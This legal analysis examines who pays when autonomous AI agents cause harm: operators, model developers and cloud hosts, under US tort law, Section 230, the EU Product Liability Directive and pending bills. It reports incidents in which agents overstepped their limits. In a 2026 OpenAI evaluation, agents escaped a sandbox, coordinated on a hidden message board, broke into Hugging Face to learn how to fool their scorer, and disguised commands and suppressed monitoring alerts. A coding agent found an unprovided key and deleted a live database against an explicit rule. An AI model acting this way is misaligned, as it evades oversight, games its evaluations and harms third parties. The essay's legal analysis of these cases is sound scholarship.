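An agent on a rented server differs from Comet because its requests come from a machine in a data centre. The operator controls a bare virtual machine, so a court following the Ninth Circuit would probably treat the operator as the person who accessed the site. The answer is less clear for a managed agent service. Ropes & Gray caution that the result may change when an AI company's system contacts a website directly, without going through the user's device. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal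 regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

### Fault or no fault

Herbosch argues that ordinary tort law can handle agents with some refinement. Courts require only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and they have long dealt with uncertain causation in medical cases. Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for much of the harm but would judge operators by how free and informed their choice was. When the task is simple and the operator is well informed, the result would be close to strict liability. This flexibility is the best reason to keep negligence, because an "operator" can be a hospital or a teenager with a rented server.

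The objection to negligence is that a stranger bears the whole loss whenever the operator was careful enough. Herbosch also concedes that negligence does little to limit how often people engage in a risky activity. An operator who takes reasonable care on each run is no more liable for 48 runs a day than for two. Herbosch is not entirely consistent about strict liability, first saying that people who never chose to deal with an agent need it against both developers and deployers, but later rejecting it for deployers as too inflexible.

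*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they were their own. This would include a private individual who runs an open-weights model in a cloud. If Anthropic ran Claude on Google's hardware, Anthropic would be liable, not Google. The best argument for the idea, made by a commenter, is that a negligence rule discourages companies from investigating their models' dangers, because the findings become evidence against them if they then deploy the model. Under no-fault liability, a company would gain nothing by staying ignorant. The same would apply to an operator who avoids reading transcripts.

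The post also includes criminal liability, with courts assessing whether the AI had the necessary intent. Another commenter objected that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches but should not be treated as having bitten the victim. This seems right about punishment, and it leaves the case for compensation intact. However, individuals could undermine both punishment and compensation by setting up a limited company with no assets to run the agent, leaving the victim with a valid claim but no money to collect.

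No-fault compensation makes most sense for strangers, such as the competitor whom the freelance agent accused of theft, because they could not avoid the agent or see how its operator ran it. The case is weaker for clients, who can negotiate terms and keep their own backups. For both groups, the rule would be worth little against small operators unless insurance were compulsory.

### The deleted database

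The freelance agent's client has a fairly strong claim, mainly in contract. Under the UETA, the deal can bind the operator even though no human read it. The operator had told the agent to find work, so there is little doubt that the deal was the operator's. Contracts for services normally carry an implied promise of reasonable care, and the operator breached that promise when the agent deleted a database the client wanted tidied. The operator would have no defence even if it had told the agent never to delete anything, because the client was not a party to that instruction. In California, AB 316 would also stop the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy.

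A negligence claim may add little to a contract claim when the loss is purely economic, because courts often limit the parties to their contractual remedies. There is still good evidence that the operator was careless, since it could have required approval for risky commands and kept a copy of the database at very little cost.

The operator's best arguments are about how much it owes. A court might reduce the damages because the client gave a freelancer it had never met the power to delete its only copy of the data. The court would probably award the cost of rebuilding the data and any lost business that the operator should have foreseen. If that came to $20,000 and the operator owned little beyond the $500 in the agent's wallet, the client's lawyer would soon ask whether the company that made the model was also liable.

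## The model developer's liability

The freelance agent's client could sue the model developer for product liability, claiming that the model was defective and that the defect destroyed the data. The client could also sue for negligence, based on the company's conduct, for instance how it tested the model and responded to warnings. Lawyers often plead both. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a suit over ChatGPT, pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

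### What counts as a defect

In American law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a missing bolt in one car. A design defect is present in every unit. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. It is hard to describe the cause of a database deletion as a manufacturing defect, because every copy of a model contains the same numbers, and the copy that deleted the client's data was identical to the others. Results differ because the software usually picks each next word partly at random, and because tasks differ.

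The client therefore has to criticise the design, which usually means proving how often the model fails and that a better one was feasible. Suppose a model tidies a million databases a year and destroys one in 200, at a cost of $20,000 each. Different training that cut the rate to one in 2,000 would prevent 4,500 losses a year, worth $90 million. Under the Learned Hand formula, a developer that refused to spend $5 million on that training would be negligent, and many courts weigh costs and benefits similarly to decide whether a design is defective. The developer has to spend more than the operator, who only had to pay for a $10 backup, because the developer's decision affects all million tasks.

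A single transcript can't prove how often the model fails. To show that, the client would have to run the model hundreds of times in the same set-up, or get a court to order the developer to hand over its test results. The developer will answer that the runtime, the instructions and the missing backup did more to cause the loss than the model did. California also lets a claimant prove a defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts tend to reserve this test for products that people understand from everyday use, so it may not apply to an agent, even though anyone would expect an agent not to delete the database it is tidying.

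Whether a model is a product is also unsettled, since courts have often treated software as a service or as information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI, a chatbot app, to proceed. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together five suits against OpenAI, but the title does not mean the court has ruled that ChatGPT is a product. Florida's attorney general has also pleaded strict liability, along with negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These cases are about chatbots, so they may settle whether a model is a product without settling how to judge an agent that acts on someone else's computer.

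Even a favourable ruling might not help the freelance agent's client, because American product liability law generally excludes purely economic loss, and courts have not agreed whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

### Care in testing, release and monitoring

Negligence suits a model with variable behaviour better, because the claimant can point to a decision the company made. Before release, a careful developer would presumably test the model as an agent, with real tools and long tasks, because a model that is harmless in conversation may cause harm when it can run shell commands. At release, the developer decides what to warn about and which safeguards to switch on. After release, a developer that also serves the model can watch for accidents and misuse.

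To prove carelessness at any of these stages, the client would need evidence beyond the deletion itself, such as a test report showing that the developer had seen the model delete data and had released the model without a warning.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles whether software is a product, which American courts are still arguing about. It lists software among products, and its preamble extends this to AI systems and to software used over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link.

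A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This almost directly answers Matthias, who thought it unfair to blame makers for machines whose behaviour they could not predict.

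The rules on evidence may matter as much as the definition. Once claimants have shown that their case is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose that evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
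- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. A claimant who has one transcript but no data on how often the agent fails would therefore have a much better chance than in the United States.

However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and data loss. It excludes property and data used purely for work. A family whose agent wiped its photographs could claim compensation, but the freelance agent's client could not, because the lost data belonged to a business. The competitor could not claim either, because the directive does not cover damage to reputation.

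A cloud service can count as part of a product if it is a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The preamble gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system. The maker of a defective related service can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, but only if the product's maker supplied the service or agreed to its supply.

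A rented server is probably not a related service if the operator chose the host, even though the agent can't run without a server. Neither the model developer nor the runtime's maintainers supplied the machine, and the preamble says that merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. A managed agent service is more likely to qualify because the host sells the machine and the runtime together. A court might even treat that host as the manufacturer of the combination, but the claimant would still have to show that something the host supplied was defective.

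### The Hugging Face break-in

The main test of a developer's responsibility so far arose from an evaluation, not a product on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and use security flaws, when the agents escaped from their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

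*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They aimed to learn from Hugging Face's data how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They thought the scorer might check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

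In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had disguised some commands as others, always on a small scale, so even the operator's records were not fully reliable. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they did not examine its safeguards. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did but provides little evidence of whether OpenAI was careful.

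According to OpenAI's own timeline, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, on 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board's significance.

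The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and ended when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI led staff to find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

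In a negligence case, the discovery of 5 July would probably hurt OpenAI most. The company can reply that it fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents then found a new one, but by then it had seen its agents reach the internet and take over an internal system, so a break-in somewhere else was arguably foreseeable. On the model's design, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some models had received rewards in training after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can reinforce the habit.

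### What the outside hosts said

The agents also passed through computers that other people rented, including one rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between customers held, and that applications are never left open like this by default. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the weakness was in the customer's code, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the customer's version had an entry point that the original software lacks.

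OpenAI and METR's investigators agree that Modal's own systems were not breached. OpenAI is slightly more critical of its own agent, reporting that it went beyond using access that had been left open and took full control inside the customer's workspace. On a second service, which OpenAI does not name, agents used an already public credential to store files in a customer's account.

Modal's explanation is plausible, but it covers only whether the platform failed. The statement does not mention any alarm at Modal while the agents were using the machine.

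### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled people about its precautions, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

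Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards that followed the incident. If other labs took similar precautions, that might help OpenAI show it met the industry's standard, though courts can find a whole industry careless.

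Other states are also investigating. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

If Hugging Face sued for its own losses, product liability would be an awkward basis, because OpenAI had never sold the research model. The EU directive would not help a company either. Hugging Face would have to base its claim mainly on how OpenAI ran the test, so the claim would be closer to one against an operator. In California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents caused the harm autonomously.

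### Why this case was easy to attribute

OpenAI trained the models, served them, gave the agents their tasks and ran the environment they escaped from, so no court will have to divide the blame between a developer and an unknown customer. OpenAI also had the transcripts and could have stopped the test.

Even so, it took a week to identify the source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events without finding out which model was behind them, or even whether it was hosted or open-weights. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source when they compared their findings. Both had found the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators might still have traced the source from the server's name, but more slowly.

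### An open-weights model on a stranger's server

If a stranger had downloaded an open-weights model, trained away its refusals and run it on servers rented under a false name, Hugging Face's logs might have looked much the same on 16 July. An investigator could trace the traffic to a host and ask who the customer was. If the investigator still could not find the customer, the model's developer might be the only remaining party with money, assuming anyone could prove which model the customer had used.

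The developer would have good defences. It could neither see the attack nor stop it, and the stranger had altered the model and committed a crime with it. The English taskforce's exception for companies with the power to prevent misuse would hardly apply after release. A claimant would have to challenge the decision to publish the model, for example by showing that the developer's own tests had found dangerous hacking skills and that its safeguards were easy to remove.

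The EU directive has gaps here too. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist or a university but perhaps not a company that releases weights to win customers for a paid service. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service, as the stranger does in this example, can legally become its manufacturer.

These rules could reward developers for giving up control, because a company that serves its own model can be at fault for monitoring it poorly, while one that publishes the weights cannot monitor it. A special duty of care before an irreversible release would correct for this, but it could also stop companies from releasing models that victims could use to investigate attacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on it with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so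 it used GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on its own machines.

### Three bills in Congress

Three pending proposals would make it clearer when developers have to pay.

| | Who would be liable | For what | On what standard | Are hosts covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | AI companies | Harm from AI systems | Product liability | Not named |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | Recklessness, with criminal penalties as well | Not named |
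| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that their agents do | Easier suits by third parties | Not named |

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares an AI system to a defective toy car and notes that a child's parents can sue the car's maker. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. The bill would end the American dispute over whether a model is a product, but a claimant would still have to show what was wrong with the model.

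Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act after the Hugging Face break-in. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan, under which developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The plan fits the OpenAI incident well, and the decision of 27 June to let the test continue would be important evidence. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill may add little to an ordinary civil claim unless it also removes other obstacles, such as the limits on claims for economic loss. It would not help either victim of the freelance agent, because that agent did not hack anyone.

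Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act was still a draft when Wu (2026) reported on it in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Contract law helps third parties, such as the competitor, the least.

The public descriptions of the bills mention AI companies, developers, users and operators, but not hosts. A host that only rents out machines would probably fall outside all three bills. A managed agent service might count as an operator under the Hawley and Murphy bill, and a host that trains its own model is also a developer. None of the bills is law, and many Republicans share President Trump's reluctance to regulate. At a White House meeting in September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", but these don't give an injured person legal grounds to sue.

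### Whether liability discourages disclosure

OpenAI published a long report on the break-in and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts. By November, California was citing the company's findings against it, including its disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to investigate less and publish nothing. METR's investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

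Staying silent is also risky for a developer. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office, not from a blog post. Under the EU directive, withholding evidence can lead a court to presume a defect. Strict liability would also remove the advantage of not knowing, as it would for operators. American evidence law offers some protection, since a claimant generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness. Courts often admit the investigation behind the repairs, but legislators could protect that as well.

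The objection is more convincing for near misses. There was no victim to report the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May, and a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason not to disclose such an episode. Liability would work better for near misses if companies also had a legal duty to report them, perhaps with a rule that plaintiffs cannot use the reports in court.

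## The host's liability in law

The freelance agent's host only rented out a machine, but it may be the only party with both money and a known address. Anyone who sues it faces two obstacles. First, intermediary protection statutes in the United States and the European Union protect hosts from many claims over material that customers store on or send through their systems. Second, even where these statutes don't apply, the claimant needs a legal rule that makes the host liable for what its customer's software did.

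### What the statutes protect

| | Section 230 (US) | Copyright safe harbour (US) | Digital Services Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it covers | Most claims over information that someone else provided | Copyright claims over material that users store | Claims over information that customers store or send |
| Effect of a complaint | None | The host must promptly remove the material | The host must promptly remove stored material if the complaint makes the illegality clear |
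| Deleting files or breaking into a system | Deletion probably not, break-ins disputed | No | Unclear |

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Its main clause, as the digital rights group EFF quotes it in *Section 230* (2019), forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Hosts qualify as online services. In *Ricci v. Teamsters* (2015), a federal appeals court protected the web host GoDaddy, which had refused to take down allegedly defamatory newsletters. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have let companies keep the protection even after the victim tells them about the material. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

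Section 230 protects a host more clearly against claims about what an agent says than about what it does. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), an overview for Congress, explains that the law does not protect a company's activities unrelated to other people's content. The freelance agent's client is complaining about lost data, not about anything the host published. However, a computer command is also information. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), one user had sent another a program that froze his computer, and an appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim that AOL should have prevented it. A host sued over a break-in could argue that Section 230 also covers the commands its customer's agent sent.

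The copyright safe harbour, section 512 of the US Copyright Act, is narrower and has more conditions. It protects a host from damages over infringing material stored "at the direction of a user". The host need not search for infringement, but it must remove the material promptly if it learns of the infringement or of facts that make it obvious, or receives a valid notice. The host must also register a contact for complaints and have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. If the freelance agent filled its disk with pirated textbooks, the operator would probably be the "user". The operator would also be the repeat infringer if the agent downloaded the books again after the host had removed them. Section 512 does not protect the host against claims over deleted data or hacking.

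The EU's Digital Services Act has separate rules for transmitting and storing information. Under Article 4, a company that merely transmits a customer's information is not liable for it, provided the company did not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what it stores at a customer's request if it has no actual knowledge of "illegal activity or illegal content" and acts promptly once it does. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

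Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor their customers. Article 16 requires hosts to accept complaints electronically, and a complaint is treated as giving the host knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that a customer's server is attacking another, with logs attached, might meet that test, but a complaint that a customer's agent is falsely accusing a competitor of stealing from customers might not, because the host would have to find out whether the accusation is true.

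The words "illegal activity" suggest that Article 6 extends beyond content. But a rented server also runs programs, and neither article mentions computation. A host could describe a break-in as a series of transmitted commands and rely on Article 4, under which a complaint does not end the protection. The victim would answer that the host was storing the attacker's software and had to act once it knew. Even if the victim wins that argument and the host loses its exemption, the host is liable only if the victim also has a claim under national law. A court can order the host to end the infringement whether or not the exemption applies. England has kept an older version of these rules from its time in the EU.

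A complaint under Article 16 must also give the exact location of the illegal material, typically a web address, which works for a post on a website. But the competitor whom the freelance agent accused of theft has only an email address, and may not know which company's machine the agent runs on.

### Whose words they are

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* protects a host only if another "information content provider" supplied the words. It defines such a provider as "any person or entity that is responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The agent wrote the accusation of theft, but an agent is neither a person nor a legal entity.

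A court would probably treat the operator as the provider. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as McCarthy quotes it, and attributed the assistant's visits to the user. But that ruling concerned a hacking statute, and the assistant worked under closer direction than the freelance agent does. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Nobody asked the freelance agent to write about a competitor, but the definition of a provider depends on who is responsible for the information, not on who chose the words, and the operator set the agent to work with an email account and no reviewer.

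More strangely, the AI might count as a provider in its own right. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) raises this possibility for chatbots and cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who warned that immunity for libellous AI output would leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone". The result would be just as bad with a hosted agent, because Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers, so the operator could say that the accusation came from "another" provider, the agent. Courts have good reason to avoid a reading that lets people escape liability for defamation by automating it.

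The company whose model generated the text could also be considered its source. This makes little difference to an ordinary host, because the text came from someone else whether the source is the operator or the model company. The host has a legal problem only if it supplied the model itself.

### When the host does more

Two rulings from March 2026 show where the line might fall. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts both cases, which concerned Facebook advertisements for fraudulent investments and were decided by Judge Richard Seeborg on the same day. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge dismissed the case because those tools were neutral and the scammers had created the content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI had written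 some of the false statements. The judge refused to apply Section 230 because he found that, although the scammers had supplied the idea, the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta".

The host of a bare virtual machine is protected under both rulings. A managed agent service is probably protected too if it only installs the runtime and keeps it running. Section 230 expressly covers companies whose software filters, analyses or organises content, though its list of functions does not include writing. The host's position would be worse if it also wrote the agent's instructions. For example, if it sold a ready-made sales agent with a standing instruction to point out competitors' dishonesty, it would have helped to develop the agent's accusations.

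A host that also supplies the model is in much the same position as Meta in *Bouck*, because its own model composed the email. Some companies seem to expect this result. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not pleaded Section 230 in a case over its chatbot, which the interviewee took as a sign that the defence was probably invalid. In Germany, according to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction after the summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. On that reasoning, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act would not help a host that supplies the model, because the article covers only information that a customer provides.

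*Bouck* is a weak precedent. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case on other grounds. The victims had argued that Meta helped write the false statements. That argument made their case a securities claim, which federal law did not let them bring in that form. Anyone who sues a host could face a similar problem, because the argument that defeats a Section 230 defence may expose the claim to another defence.

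Hosts do not appear to lose Section 230 protection by using AI to look for abuse. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a court in the same district held that moderating content with generative AI did not remove that protection.

Even a host with a good defence may have to pay for a long lawsuit. In *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that a company which loses an early argument over Section 230 cannot appeal immediately. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argues for EFF that smaller services will respond by taking down lawful speech. Cope campaigns for strong protection, but the incentive exists because defending a case through trial could cost a host far more than a $20-a-month customer will ever pay it.

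### Negligence and aiding a wrong

Where no statute protects the host, the claimant will usually plead negligence. American law generally imposes no duty to stop one stranger from harming another, unless the defendant has a special relationship with one of them. A host that merely fails to act is therefore hard to sue. In *Bouck*, the judge let the negligence claim proceed without a special relationship because Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act. A managed agent service also does more, since it chooses the runtime's settings and decides when to install security fixes.

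Landlord cases might support a duty that begins when a host learns of a problem. In *Uccello v. Laudenslayer* (1975), a California court held that a landlord who actually knew of a tenant's dangerous dog, and had the power to have it removed, owed a duty of care to a visitor. A host that has received a credible complaint about an agent has similar knowledge and similar power to remove it. Extending the rule to hosts would be a big step, however, because the dog had injured a child, whereas agents mostly cause financial loss.

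A claimant could also argue that a host which keeps serving a customer after a complaint is aiding the customer's wrong. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of victims of an Islamic State attack had sued social media companies for letting the group use their platforms. The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, whereas the companies had known in general that the group was there but treated it like any other user. The case was about an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting. A host that ignores one complaint about one rented server probably does not meet the Court's standard, but a host that moves the customer to a new address so that the agent can avoid being blocked may well meet it.

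A host's liability will depend largely on whether what its software detects counts as the company's knowledge. Meta said that no person had reviewed the advertisements in *Bouck*. The judge answered that Meta had chosen automated review and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman criticises the judge on his blog for skipping the question of when a machine "knows" something. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think that a claimant alleging indirect liability for false advertising would probably need to show that the company knew more than routine processing reveals. If courts applied the judge's approach to hosts, a host that scanned its machines for abuse could be treated as knowing what unread alarms had reported, and might decide not to scan. Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses this problem by saying that hosts do not lose their protection merely because they investigate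 voluntarily and in good faith.

None of these difficulties arises when the host's own product was unsafe. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that claims about the design of an AI system are more likely to proceed than claims about other people's content. The same reasoning should apply to a host's controls and security. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reported that attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw at the cloud company Railway and stolen customers' AI keys. A customer who sued over the resulting charges would be challenging Railway's security rather than another user's speech.

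### The PocketOS deletion

Railway was also the cloud provider in the PocketOS case of April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted a live database. Railway hosted the data and provided the interface the agent used to delete it, but did not host the agent, which found Railway's key on PocketOS's computer. Companies that host agents offer the same kind of interface, so the case is a good test of how far a cloud company is accountable for its design.

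*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the customer's account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It found a key that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway never warned him that the key could also delete data. After the agent deleted the production data, the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

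The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation of its own acts is weak evidence. The deletion command is better evidence, and both companies published it.

Railway agrees on most of the facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately. Within days, Railway extended the delay to both. It had also kept separate disaster backups, so the data was not lost. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Cooper blamed a "rogue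 customer AI" with a fully permissioned key.

Crane wrote that every Railway key has full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers can limit a key to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that PocketOS's key had the widest access available, though he conceded that the set-up screen did not make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary keys restrict where a key works, not what it can do there. A key limited to the test environment would presumably have kept the live database safe, but a key for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data.

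Railway had some warning. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban, another customer, reported deleting the wrong volume by the same kind of command on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that such commands bypass the 48-hour safeguard. The reply has no exact date, so it may have come after the PocketOS deletion. But Railway had already documented that the command was permanent, so it knew how its interface worked. The documentation also gives Railway a defence, because PocketOS could have read it.

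People have to bear the agent's share of the fault. Some of it might belong to Cursor and Anthropic, whose product searched for a key it had not been given and broke an explicit rule against destructive commands. PocketOS chose to let that product work where it could reach a live key, and had no recent backup outside Railway. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane accepted part of the blame, telling a critic, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

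Railway's fault lies mainly in how long the harm lasted. It had already built a 48-hour delay for people who clicked a button on its website, so it can hardly say that the precaution was too expensive or that nobody had thought of it. A delay would have limited the harm to a brief outage instead of a lost weekend. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. If the data took only 30 minutes to restore, a faster response would have prevented most of the damage.

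PocketOS is probably more to blame for the deletion, and Railway for much of what followed. Most American states reduce a careless claimant's damages by its share of the fault. If PocketOS lost $100,000 and a court found it 60% responsible, it could recover at most $40,000 in a state like California, and nothing in many other states, because its share was more than half. Its contract with Railway might reduce the sum further. The car rental firms had no contract with Railway and were not careless, but they would have to overcome the usual limits on claims for economic loss.

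Railway's position is weaker when the agent is its own. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo alleges that Railway's built-in agent deleted a database after he had asked it only to analyse a connection error. Abdelwahab says this agent presents destructive operations for review before carrying them out. If the customer's account is accurate, the review either failed or did not make the consequences clear, and Railway could not blame the deletion on a customer's AI.

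### Arguments for making hosts pay

Public registries show which company controls an internet address, so an investigator can often identify the host within minutes, even if the customer gave a false name. The host can stop the agent by switching off one machine, without the operator's help and without knowing which model the agent uses.

A host can also spread the cost of harm across its customers. Suppose agents on a million rented machines cause $5 million a year in losses that nobody else can pay. Covering those losses would cost each customer about 42 cents a month. Economists like this kind of rule because the price of an activity then includes the cost of the harm it does, and a host that found cheap ways to prevent harm could undercut its competitors.

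Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This would cover Railway's instant deletions, but not a host whose only choice was to accept a customer. Reed and colleagues similarly want regulators to divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud hosts, funded their research, although the proposal does not obviously favour hosts.

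### Arguments against

Hosts see very little of what agents do, and most of their customers are doing nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of a million machines run harmful agents, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A host that switched off every flagged machine would shut down 90 machines running harmful agents and 9,999 belonging to lawful customers. Some of those 9,999 would be running shops or hospital booking systems, so switching them off could do more damage than the agents.

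Hosts would also have a financial reason to be too cautious. If a host makes $5 a month from a $20 server, a one in 4,000 monthly chance of a $20,000 claim would, on average, use up the whole profit. The host would do better to refuse anyone who mentioned agents, but those would be the careful operators. Large hosts could afford lawyers and insurance that small ones could not, and determined wrongdoers could rent machines in countries without such a rule.

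Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability even on AI makers. Hosts are further from the harm than AI makers, so holding them strictly liable would probably require new legislation. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises an argument by a scholar named Shaheen that companies should receive Section 230's protection only after taking measures to prevent harm. This would reward careful hosts, but a host would not know whether its measures were sufficient until a court ruled, perhaps years later.

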